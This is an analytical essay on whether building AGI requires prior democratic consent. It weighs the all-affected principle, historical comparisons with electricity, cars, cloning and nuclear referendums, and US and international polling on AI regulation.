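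*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, is the most developed later version of the argument. They borrowed the name from the "resource curse", the idea that oil wealth corrupts politics, and focused on incentives, arguing that states and companies that earn their money from AI have little reason to invest in people. They thought this outcome was avoidable. Among other things, they wanted developers to build AI that makes ordinary people more productive and to spread it widely, so that people stay economically important for longer. This proposal directly challenges companies that try to automate everything a person could still do.

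Amodei's remedy relies mainly on government. He wants a more robust tax policy, perhaps aimed at AI companies in particular, and a revival of philanthropy. He warns billionaires that if they don't support a good version of the tax, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". That warning is sound as long as a mob can still threaten billionaires, but if he is right about leverage, it gets weaker every year. The essay gives another reason to act quickly. Amodei observes that AI datacenters already account for a substantial part of American growth, which ties the government's interests to those of the technology companies. Governments would therefore have to pass the taxes while they still depend on the people the taxes are meant to protect.

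*Gradual Disempowerment* forecasts how institutions would work without human workers, which nobody has yet observed, and it may well prove too gloomy. It doesn't show that every automated task weakens democracy. Replacing taxi drivers removes very little of the public's influence over the state, while replacing soldiers, tax officials and most of the workforce would remove a great deal. A democracy that wanted to preserve that influence would have to consider automation as a whole, but Amodei's post mostly discusses one deployment at a time.

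### A budget nobody reads

A legislature could ask an AI system to draft the national budget. The system might produce several thousand pages, the leaders of each party look at a summary, and the members approve the budget without reading it.

Strictly speaking, using an AI to draft the budget is task automation, because drafting is a job and the legislature assigned it. The members could have voted no, and they could switch to another system next year. Nobody has given the AI any authority, and a court would find that the elected members had passed the budget. Politicians also voted on long bills they hadn't read before AI was drafting them.

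But a budget consists of thousands of political decisions about whose hospital gets a new wing and whose bus route is cut. If no member knows that the budget cuts a bus route, no member decided to cut it. When human staff draft a bill, someone knows what is in it. The staff work for members who answer to voters, and a rival party's staff can check the text for problems. On a practical reading of "authority", the legislature in this example has handed over every choice that the summary leaves out.

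Whether the legislature can still reject the AI's draft budget and write its own matters more than whether its members read every page. In the first year, it can do both, because the economists in the old budget office can check the draft and help write another. Ten years later, the office has closed to save money, its economists are gone, and the budget has become too intricate for anyone to take apart. The members still vote on it, but rejecting it would leave the country without a budget, and they could get another only by asking the AI again. At some point in those ten years, automating a task became handing over government, though nobody ever voted for that change.

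The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears something similar on a larger scale. Castro quotes him as worrying that within five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science. Sam Altman told the United Nations Security Council in September that AI systems could come to make decisions "that people no longer understand or control".

Amodei wrote that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination". The tenth-year budget is formally legitimate, since elected members passed it by the proper procedure, but self-determination has mostly gone. If he means both words seriously, he has to oppose that budget, even though every step toward it was the kind of automation he finds "clearly desirable in many cases". The practical remedy, though dull and expensive, would be to keep the budget office open and pay people to do slowly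 what a machine does at once, so that the legislature can still reject a budget.

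## Whether a democracy must first decide to build the technology

Amodei agrees that nobody chose him. He told Anderson Cooper on CBS's *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and people were making the decisions about AI. Cooper asked, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?" Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." Rogelberg (2026) quotes the exchange in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, for Fortune. CBS broadcast the interview on 16 November 2025, a year before the argument with Axios, and Amodei was not answering Lovely. The exchange drew attention again when Bolt wrote about it in late November 2026.

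Lovely and Amodei therefore agree on the facts but disagree about whether anyone needed to elect Amodei. Amodei told Cooper that his discomfort was one reason he had always argued for regulation, which can begin after work on the technology has started. Lovely treats it as obvious that a democracy must decide before that work starts, and offers no argument for this view.

CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* quotes Amodei calling the development of AI "an experiment", on which Anthropic was trying to put "bumpers or guardrails". That description supports asking the public first, because a scientist who experiments on people needs their consent, however good the guardrails are. But medical researchers ask each subject separately, and if AI companies had to do the same, any one of eight billion people could veto AI. Lovely wants a collective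 decision, which would bind the losing side too. If a referendum approved AGI by 60 to 40, the 40% would still be part of what he calls a nonconsensual gamble. So individual consent can't be his standard, and he needs to explain which decisions the public should make together.

### The case for deciding first

Democratic theorists have long discussed the all-affected principle, which seems to apply here. Under it, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a part in making it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the basic intuition that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because without one they are likely to be subject to forces they can't control.

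Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, applied the principle to an old problem. A group can't decide by vote who belongs to it, because someone must first settle who gets to vote. Goodin's answer was to include everyone with something at stake. But whom a decision affects depends on its outcome, which nobody knows before the vote, so he concluded that everyone it might possibly affect should have a vote. Followed strictly, this gives almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything.

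Giving everyone in the world a vote on a town's parking would be absurd. It is much less absurd for AGI, which could replace most labor or kill everyone, and so affects people in every country. AGI is therefore a strong example for Lovely, but his own remedies also fail the principle. An American referendum would leave out about 96% of the people concerned, and no existing institution could hold a worldwide vote. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* makes a general version of this objection, arguing that Goodin's expansive reading is the only coherent one, but that anyone who accepts it can no longer use the principle for its original purpose of drawing the boundaries of a democracy.

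It is also unclear whether the votes should be equal. Torbjörn Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, describes a variant that gives people influence in proportion to their stakes. A translator of 30 has more to lose from automation than a pensioner. Faster medicine matters more to a patient with an incurable disease than to most other people. The risk of extinction makes the stakes somewhat more equal, since extinction would kill everyone alive. But it would also deprive people not yet born of their lives, and they can't vote.

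A more basic difficulty is that many private choices deeply affect other people without giving them a vote. The philosopher Robert Nozick made the point in 1974 with the example of a woman who has four suitors. Her choice may shape all their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries, so being affected isn't enough to earn a vote. Political philosophers who accept this often prefer the rival all-subjected principle, which gives a say in the law to those who are subject to it. *Enfranchising all subjected* (Goodin and Arrhenius 2024) reconstructs the principle sympathetically before raising problems with it. A company that trains a model commands nobody, so on this view Amodei has broken no democratic rule. The public has its say when it elects the people who write the laws that Anthropic must obey.

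Lovely's best reply to Nozick is that the technology is dangerous. The woman has a right to decide whom she marries, but nobody has a right to risk strangers' lives for a project, however worthwhile. The Information's August profile of Amodei, translated as 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), reports that he himself once gave a 25% chance that AI would turn out very badly. "Very badly" could include many outcomes short of extinction. Still, no regulator would license a power station whose owner gave a 25% chance that it would turn out very badly, and even people who had never bought its electricity would expect to be consulted.

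*The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Torres, 2026) centres on this danger. In the article, published by Truthdig in September, the philosopher Émile P. Torres accuses AI companies of "unilaterally deploying extremely dangerous technologies" without the people's consent while claiming to respect democracy. The accusation is close to Lovely's, but deploying is a later step than building. A government could meet an objection to deployment by testing each finished model and deciding whether to release it. That would be too late to meet Lovely's objection, because the model would already have been built. Torres's version is easier to defend for today's systems, which do most of their harm once people use them, while Lovely's is stronger for systems that might be dangerous inside the laboratory.

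The rest of the argument concerns irreversibility. Democracies can safely let people try things because voters can change their minds, and the next majority can usually repeal a bad law. That safeguard fails if a mistake removes the power to correct it. Extinction is the extreme case, but a society can also lose that power gradually. *Extinction-level capitalism*, by the writer and lawyer Butterick, draws on the political theorist Langdon Winner, who warned that once a technology is entrenched, people come to regard its requirements as facts of life, and those who won't accept them are "dismissed as dreamers and fools". For example, a vote on cars today would in effect be a vote on whether suburbs should continue to function.

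Deciding early also has a drawback, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is young, society can easily change the technology's course but doesn't yet know what the effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, change has become slow and expensive. Voters in 2019 would have had to judge AGI from programs that wrote passable paragraphs. They might well not have taken the question seriously, and their approval would have meant little as consent.

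### The case for permission by default

In a liberal democracy, people may generally do whatever the law doesn't forbid. An inventor doesn't have to show that the public wants an invention, and if it causes harm, elected bodies pass rules. In *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence*, written for a taxpayers' group, McGarry (2026) presents AI as the latest in a line of revolutions that includes the automobile, mass electrification and mobile phones. He stresses that AI is "iterative", arriving in stages.

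That gives defenders of Amodei a good practical argument. If AI comes by stages, it is hard to say when the public should have voted. Nobody in 2018 proposed to build AGI all at once. Researchers trained a language model, then a larger one, and each step looked like ordinary software research.

Lovely hasn't answered this point. He could reply that legislators constantly draw lines across gradual processes, as they do with speed limits and the age of majority, and that nobody has yet crossed the line he asks about, recursive self-improvement. This reply works reasonably well for the future but less well for his complaint about the past, because a person can hardly have ignored a decision point that nobody could see.

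A second argument rests mainly on liberalism. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley objects to what he calls "homogenizing democracy", in which the majority's beliefs about a good life determine how everyone lives. Liberal societies have rules against this. For example, Christians may not force their neighbours to go to church. By the same reasoning, a majority that dislikes AI shouldn't be able to keep it from a minority who want to use it.

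Lovely would probably say that a neighbour's churchgoing doesn't put anyone out of work or at risk of death. Masley's rule protects choices that mainly affect the person who makes them, and if AGI does what Amodei expects, it will also affect people who don't use it. A minority that wanted to live without AGI would have its way of life overridden too. The liberal argument is therefore very good for chatbots but much weaker for a general substitute for labor.

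*Against “Democratizing AI”* (Himmelreich 2022) is the most careful academic case against having more people take part in more decisions about AI, from development to deployment. Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, argues that such participation doesn't answer any real demand for legitimacy, duplicates the institutions that already govern, uses resources in ways that create injustices, is morally short-sighted, and is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt calls for it. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

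Several of these objections do not apply to Lovely. Himmelreich worries that endless consultation burdens people, especially those with little time, but Lovely wants one very large decision. The objection about duplication does apply to him. Elected legislatures already exist, and any of them could ban the development of AGI next month. On this view, the democratic process Lovely wants has been available all along and has not produced a ban.

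Lovely would probably reply that an unused power isn't a decision. CBS News pointed out in 2025 that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers even to test their systems for safety, which left the companies largely to police themselves. Rejecting a ban after debate would be consent in some sense, but it isn't obvious that a legislature consents by never taking up the question. Amodei's own proposals give this reply a little support. According to The New Republic, he suggested in June that government should "have the power to block or deter deployment" of models it considers too risky. That would be permission in advance, at least for individual models, and it would make little sense if permission by default were enough.

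In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight sceptical arguments as traps that are plausible at first glance but mistaken. They also concede that people still disagree about what "democratizing AI" means. This disagreement matters here because Himmelreich can be right about wide participation without answering Lovely's single question.

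In a simpler, popular defence of Amodei, Bolt argued in Townhall that it was OK that no one had elected him. People who defend AI this way usually appeal to the market. They argue that anyone who dislikes the product can decline it, and that its many users have shown their approval more convincingly than any poll could.

Buying a product expresses approval, but on a narrower question than whether the technology should be built. A person who asks Claude to fix a spreadsheet has judged it useful for that task. They may still think the world would be better off without AGI, just as a commuter may drive to work every day and wish the city had built a tram. New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* makes a related distinction between access to a technology and a fair collective procedure for deciding matters of public concern. A technology can be widely available without any such procedure.

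Anthropic's customer base weakens this defense further. In late 2025, about 80% of its revenue came from businesses, and roughly 300,000 of them used Claude. In most of these cases, an employer adopted the product. If the employer then needs fewer staff, the workers it lets go never bought Claude, and declining to use it would not have saved their jobs. Lovely doesn't make this argument in his article, but it follows from his emphasis on labor.

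Amodei discusses refusal in a passage of his 2024 essay that the British commentator North (2025) reproduces. He calls people turning down the benefits of AI "the opt-out problem", and compares them to the anti-vaccine movement and the Luddites. He does not think it right to coerce them, but he worries about people who miss out on cures and says less about people who might want to escape the harms. North replies that a person might reasonably opt out of AI's effect on social media and opt in to its health benefits. Opting out of the social media effect is hard in practice, since falsehoods that other people believe can still decide an election.

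David Hume made a similar objection in 1748 to philosophers who thought people consent to a government by continuing to live under it. He compared these people to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and supposedly accepts the captain's authority because he doesn't jump into the sea.

### Electricity, cars, cloning and AGI

McGarry's comparisons with earlier technologies don't all support the same conclusion. The table adds human reproductive cloning, which means creating a child who is a genetic copy of another person.

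| Technology | Can non-users avoid its effects? | Can society undo the step? | Did voters or legislators decide first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Largely, apart from pollution | In principle, at enormous cost | Locally, when cities licensed cables |
| Cars | No, since everyone shares the streets | Yes, street by street | In a few places |
| Human reproductive cloning | Yes, though the cloned child has no choice | It can end the practice | Yes, in many countries |
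| AGI | No, if Amodei's forecasts are right | Possibly not | No |

Electricity is the strongest example in favor of permission by default. It changed nearly everything about daily life, and no country held a vote on whether to have it. Thomas Edison did need permission from New York's aldermen to lay cables for the power station he opened in 1882, but they were deciding only about the use of the streets. Hardly anyone now thinks that electrification was illegitimate. This is a problem for Lovely, who bases his demand on how "transformative" AI will be, because if that alone made prior consent necessary, electricity should have needed it too.

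Cars are a more mixed example than their defenders think. The World Health Organization puts road deaths at about 1.2 million a year, and more than a fifth of the dead are pedestrians, so people can't avoid the danger by not owning a car. Some democracies did decide first. The Swiss canton of Graubünden banned cars in 1900, and its voters repeatedly refused to lift the ban before accepting cars in 1925. The canton survived both the ban and its repeal. Voters could change their minds because a decision to ban or allow cars is easy to reverse, at least in the early years. The canton also had the advantage that cars driven elsewhere, such as in Zurich, did it no harm.

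Liberal democracies sometimes forbid a technology before anybody has used it, as they did with human cloning. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and many countries banned human cloning over the following years. In Britain, a High Court judge ruled in November 2001 that the existing law on embryos didn't cover cloned ones, and within three weeks Parliament had made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman's womb. Nobody is known to have cloned a person since. Amodei's complaint that legislatures are slow is therefore true in general, but not in every case.

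The British ban was easier than a ban on AGI would be. Cloning a person earns very little money and gives no country a military advantage. Parliament could also define the banned act in a sentence, while nobody agrees on when a model becomes AGI. Elected representatives made the decision without a referendum, so the example supports prior consent only through the ordinary legislature, which is the form Amodei's defenders already favour.

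A narrower premise than Lovely's fits all four cases better: a democracy should decide first when people can't escape a serious danger and may not be able to undo it. Under this premise, electricity didn't require a prior decision but AGI does, provided that Amodei's beliefs about the technology are roughly right. The premise also makes the extinction charge more important than it first appears in the newsletter. Without that charge, Lovely would have to explain why earlier inventions that destroyed whole trades needed no vote, and he would have to rely on the scale and permanence of the job losses.

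### How much Amodei decided

Even if someone should have asked the public, Amodei may not be the person to blame. Lovely says that Amodei, more than "perhaps anyone else", made the decision for everyone, but supports this only with a link to Roose, who published a book this autumn on the pursuit of superintelligence. Amodei's years at OpenAI provide more detailed evidence.

At OpenAI, Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, early versions of the technology behind ChatGPT. He told Fortune in 2023 that he and some colleagues had come to believe that models would keep improving as developers put more computing power into them, with "almost no end to this", and that safety work was needed as well. According to Karen Hao's history of the company, *Empire of AI* (2025), Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand advanced chips, when researchers considered a few dozen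 a large number. Amodei wanted to use all of them at once on a single model, while some colleagues wanted to increase the number gradually. He insisted, arguing that OpenAI should get ahead and then take time over the release, and the company's leaders backed him.

So a few people made a recognizable decision in private. The Information's profile, in the version by 凤凰网科技, adds that before training began, Amodei's safety team feared GPT-3 might be AGI, and that this fear delayed Microsoft's billion-dollar investment by months. While OpenAI was still encouraging staff to publish, Amodei pushed for reviews of dangerous information and made much of his team's code private. He wrote memos on a computer not connected to any network and handed out printed copies.

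His reasons for secrecy were respectable, since instructions for building something dangerous can help reckless people build it. But secrecy undermines the defence that the public agreed by staying silent. If developers don't disclose that they think their project might be AGI, legislators can't forbid it on those grounds. Amodei was also inconsistent in his caution. In January 2020 he and his colleagues published the "scaling laws", which showed how predictably language models improved with more data, computing power and size, and which any competitor could use as guidance.

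Other people have at least as good a claim to have started the race. Hassabis and his co-founders set up DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI, when Amodei was still working on biology. At OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman also wanted to scale up, and Altman approved it. Altman released ChatGPT in November 2022, nearly two years after Amodei had left, and that led the rest of the industry to pursue language models in earnest. Anthropic had an early version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it feared setting off a race, as Time magazine later reported.

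Lovely is therefore right to say "perhaps." Amodei probably did more than almost anyone to establish the method of making language models as large as possible as fast as possible, but he did not set the goal or make the product that turned it into an industry. "Made that decision for the rest of us" describes a group of perhaps a dozen people better than it describes him alone.

### "Others would build it"

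Anthropic's usual answer is that powerful AI was coming anyway. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company didn't follow it, others would nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. Anthropic concludes in Claude's constitution that if the technology is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front.

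The evidence from the years when Amodei's choices mattered most is against him. Hao found that even after GPT-3, Google's leaders turned down a proposal by Jeff Dean, the head of its research division, to pool the company's efforts into one giant model, and changed their minds only when ChatGPT frightened them. Google had invented the underlying design and had the money, so it was the obvious rival to build the technology anyway. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China would have got a billion dollars for something so vaguely defined.

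Others might still have built the technology without OpenAI. DeepMind wanted AGI, computing power was getting cheaper, and somebody would probably have noticed that larger models worked better. OpenAI's hurry seems to have brought the date forward, perhaps by a few years. Those years matter because slow legislatures would have needed them, and Amodei now says that society needs more time.

The defence is much better today, because if Anthropic closed, its rivals would hire the staff and continue. A person can consistently think that Amodei should not have pushed so hard in 2019 and that he does more good by staying in 2026. The defence is still awkward for him, because his earlier work helped create the rivals he now cites, and founding Anthropic added another competitor to a race he feared.

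Even if the defence were entirely sound, it would show only that Amodei's choice was reasonable, not that he had permission. The law lets a surgeon operate on an unconscious patient when waiting would be fatal and there is nobody to ask, but it expects the surgeon to ask once the patient wakes up. Anthropic has existed for more than five years and could have asked the public at any point.

The defence also concerns a single company's choice, while Lovely is asking about a collective decision. Every developer can truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve nothing. Governments exist partly to deal with this by making rules that apply to everybody at once. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a response to Amodei's January essay, extends this reasoning to countries, arguing that if the technology is as dangerous as its makers say, competition between great powers becomes reckless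 and only international cooperation is adequate.

Such a rule would be extremely demanding. In 2025 Jack Clark, Amodei's co-founder, summarized what researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, thought it would take. Governments would track shipments of advanced chips, fit the chips with hardware that reveals their location, gather them into a small number of registered datacenters, and inspect the datacenters. China would have to agree, and an American vote can't force it to. Anyone who thinks China would never agree has a serious reason to doubt that an American refusal could have prevented AGI, but less reason to call AGI inevitable, since chip factories are among the largest and hardest-to-hide objects in modern industry.

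Amodei seems to have changed his position. In January he thought that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable. By 13 September, in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said "We need to slow down." He can consistently believe that AI is impossible to stop but only difficult to slow, and he may be right. But if governments can slow it, the public doesn't simply have to adjust to its arrival, and "others would build it" is no longer a reason to exclude them from deciding how soon it comes.

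## Whether the public would vote against it

If governments can slow AI down, it matters what voters would tell them to do. Lovely is sure voters would reject AGI, and his claim that Amodei's work is incompatible with democracy depends on that prediction.

Polls seem at first to support him. Three weeks before his article, a center at USC Annenberg, a journalism and communication school in Los Angeles, released an October survey of 2,980 Americans. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reported that 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, as did 68% of Republicans and 73% of daily AI users.

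The USC survey doesn't test Lovely's prediction, because a respondent could call for more regulation and still hope that Anthropic succeeds, just as most people who want strict rules for airlines also want to fly. Lovely's questions on X concerned AGI, technology that replaces labor, and recursive self-improvement. Voters might answer each differently, and pollsters have covered AGI much better than the other two.

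### Building AGI

More Americans dislike AI than like it. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that used random samples and found more negative than positive answers in all of them. When Pew surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026, 52% were "more concerned than excited" and 9% were more excited than concerned. In an October Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". However, people who dislike AI wouldn't necessarily ban it.

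The most direct evidence about AGI comes from a survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The survey ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Respondents first read a description of "expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems that "perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks", which is close to AGI. The institute's report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), found that 17% thought nobody should ever develop such AI, and another 40% wanted development to stop until developers could show that it was safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

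People were warier of "superhuman AI", which the institute defined much as others define superintelligence. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% said it should never be developed, and 34% said it should be developed only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe.

Campaigners have overstated what these numbers show. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said in a statement from the institute that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who wanted maximum speed as opponents of a race, including people with no opinion and people happy for companies to develop superhuman AI in the ordinary course of business.

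More recent polls suggest that most Americans would rather slow AI than stop it. This is also the headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, gave respondents four options for how fast American AI companies should move. 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate the systems' safety.

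Voters' support for a policy depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a survey on 10 and 11 June in which 1,007 likely voters were offered policies in pairs. They preferred a ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved them safe, to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

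The institute recruited those voters from online panels that anyone can join, a method Roser considers too unreliable to use. He points to a poll of this kind in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a random sample, the figure was 3%. The institute's exact percentages may be wrong. But the same people answered both questions about the ban, so a biased panel can't easily explain why the ban lost two-thirds of its support.

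The table runs roughly from the mildest policy to the most drastic.

| What respondents could support | Survey | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|
| More government regulation of AI | Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, October 2026 | 76% |
| Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 86% |
| An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 64% |
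| Stopping powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, with slower development as an alternative | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 30% |
| A temporary ban, with mandatory standards as the alternative | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 21% |
| Never developing superhuman AI | Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 30% |
| Never developing expert-level AI | Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 17% |

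If Americans voted tomorrow on letting companies build AGI as they are doing now, they would probably say no, as Lovely predicts. But fewer than one in five would rule AGI out for good, and "incompatible" is accurate only if the public's refusal is close to permanent. If the 40% who want proof of safety got proof that satisfied them, a democratic process could still let Anthropic build AGI, though later and under rules it didn't write.

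A lot would then depend on who declared the technology safe. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the Future of Life Institute's survey report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), international scientific organizations came first when respondents chose who should decide about advanced AI, and the companies developing it came fourth.

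### Replacing workers

These pollsters asked people how they felt about losing jobs. None asked people whether they would build a general substitute for human labor, which is a harder question to answer.

Elon University in North Carolina came closest to offering the public a choice when it surveyed American adults between 14 and 18 May 2026. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 64% agreed AI would undermine our sense of purpose "by replacing human beings in most tasks", while 36% agreed it would help us find greater purpose by freeing us from "most routine tasks". The wording biases the comparison a little, because losing routine tasks is a smaller change than losing most tasks. The statements are also about meaning and don't mention money.

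Many Americans also worry about AI's economic effects. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, 71% were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. A year later, in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to protect the country's workers. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed a worried 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota who could already picture driverless trucks running on the interstate around the clock.

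Fear of unemployment doesn't determine how people would vote, though. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 61% called mass unemployment a good reason not to develop expert-level AI, but 65% called the elimination of dangerous jobs a good reason to develop it. A government can also protect workers without banning the technology, through measures Amodei proposes such as retraining or taxes on AI companies.

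Lovely's forecast is plausible here, perhaps more so than for AGI in general, because proof that an AI is safe would not give anybody their job back. But it has also been tested less. Most wage earners would surely reject a machine "designed to replace their labor" if the ballot offered nothing in return. If it also promised every household a share of the profits, I doubt anyone could predict the result from existing surveys, since no pollster cited here has asked about that version.

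### AI that builds its successors

Pollsters have asked least about recursive self-improvement. The Future of Life Institute came closest when it asked whether "systems improving without human permission" was a reason not to develop expert-level AI, and 59% called it a good reason. For superhuman AI, 64% said the same of "systems improving beyond human intervention".

Both phrases describe people losing control, which is what makes self-improvement frightening, but a company could also let Claude design its successor and have engineers approve each step. Someone who objects to losing control might accept that arrangement. The AI Policy Institute's finding has the same problem. It shows that 82% of likely voters think companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, a condition Amodei would say he also supports.

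Better-informed people were more worried. The Future of Life Institute tested its respondents on what current AI can do. Among the highest scorers, 75% saw AI improving beyond human intervention as a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 52% of the lowest scorers. Teaching voters about AI might therefore increase opposition, though people who already follow AI closely differ from others in many other ways.

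### Cures, China and pauses

Any campaign for a yes vote would talk about medicine. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, the highest figure for any benefit or risk it tested. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which is unconnected to the USC survey, interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March. Only 17% expected AI's overall effect on the country to be positive over the next ten years, but 57% were positive about its effect on medical research. Many people evidently want the cures without AI's other effects. A ballot on AGI might not let them choose that, since Amodei expects the same systems to do the research and displace workers.

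Mentioning China moves opinion less than politicians seem to expect. In a 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, 19% of respondents preferred policies to develop AI as quickly as possible. That rose to 33% after they considered China becoming the world leader, but 50% still wanted limits. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

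Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, described an April survey of 2,702 registered voters that used a blunter question about the tradeoff. A majority chose stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Many Americans still care about the race. In the Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, and three times as many people thought China was ahead as thought the United States was. Opponents of a ban could appeal to a real fear of falling behind China.

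A restriction gets more support when it is called a pause. In 2023, after an open letter asked developers to stop training the largest models for six months, YouGov and Rethink Priorities polled Americans about the idea. According to the Jamestown Foundation, YouGov found 58–61% in favor, depending on the framing, and Rethink Priorities found 51%. Neither organization asked people to give up the technology. Arguments about AI's benefits can also weaken support for rules. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) report an experiment on 2,142 Americans in which those who read positive messages about AI and the environment wanted less regulation.

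### Other countries

Lovely asked Amodei whether the public of any country would choose to build AGI. American polls can't settle that question, and Americans are among the most pessimistic people in the world about AI. In spring 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. Half of Americans were more concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

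Chinese opinion of AI differs even more from American opinion. *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026), a blog post, quotes Vivian Wang of The New York Times, who cited a KPMG survey of 47 countries. In that survey, 69% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. Chinese people may be careful about what they tell pollsters, though giving an opinion about AI is hardly dissent.

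*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), a much larger study, supports the same conclusion. Flanders and Nungsari used provisional World Values Survey data on whether 40,960 people in 24 country samples judged AI good or bad for humanity, and sorted the respondents into eleven groups by their other values. The share with a favorable view of AI ranged from 49.1% in the least favorable group to 62.2% in the most favorable.

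People in wealthy countries with strong welfare states or labor protections aren't necessarily hopeful about AI. *What is Work For?* (2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Denmark, India, Britain and the United States, conducted in June and July. Only 14% of the Britons expected AI's economic effects to benefit ordinary citizens. Britain is one of the few places outside America where pollsters have asked about a ban. In January 2025 YouGov polled more than 2,300 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, and 60% supported banning the development of AI smarter than humans.

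People can like AI without being willing to vote for a machine that can replace them, and survey respondents in Seoul or Shanghai may be thinking of a translation app. Still, Lovely has no evidence for the claim that every public would vote no, and the worldwide surveys give reason to doubt it. If even one large country voted yes, that would matter a good deal to everyone else.

### From a poll to a ballot

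People answer a poll before anyone has campaigned, their answers have no consequences, and those who would never bother to vote count as much as those who would. In September 2012 a poll found that about 60% of Californians supported a ballot measure to make companies label genetically modified food. Food and chemical companies then spent about $46 million against it, warning about higher grocery bills, and the measure lost with 48.6% of the vote. AI companies have far more money than that, and they could also make their case through a product that voters use every day.

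However, voters have refused technologies that governments and industry badly wanted. Austria had finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, when it held a referendum on 5 November 1978. The opponents won with 50.5%, a margin of under 30,000 votes, and the plant has never run. The vote was partly about the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky. He had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave conservatives who favored nuclear power a reason to vote no. Even so, a democracy rejected a nuclear plant that was already built, which is more than Lovely's critics usually think possible.

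Sweden's 1980 referendum on nuclear power shows how much depends on who writes the options. That March, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island, voters chose among three plans that all ended in a phase-out, so nobody could vote to keep nuclear power. Two of the plans, which got 18.9% and 39.1% of the vote, allowed up to twelve reactors to operate first. The third, which would have closed the reactors within ten years, got 38.7%. Parliament set 2010 as the final date for the phase-out, but in June 2010 it voted to allow replacement reactors instead, and six of the twelve still run.

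Italians voted against nuclear power twice, each time soon after a disaster. In November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl, between 72% and 81% voted yes to three proposals on technical matters such as payments to towns that accepted power stations. None ordered a plant to close, but the government treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power and closed them all. In June 2011, three months after the accident at Fukushima, 94% voted to repeal a law that would have revived the industry. Turnout was 55%, and many supporters of nuclear power had presumably stayed at home, hoping to keep it below the 50% needed for the vote to count.

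The result of a referendum on AI might depend just as much on its date. More people would vote against AI the week after a serious AI accident than the week after the discovery of a cure for a common cancer.

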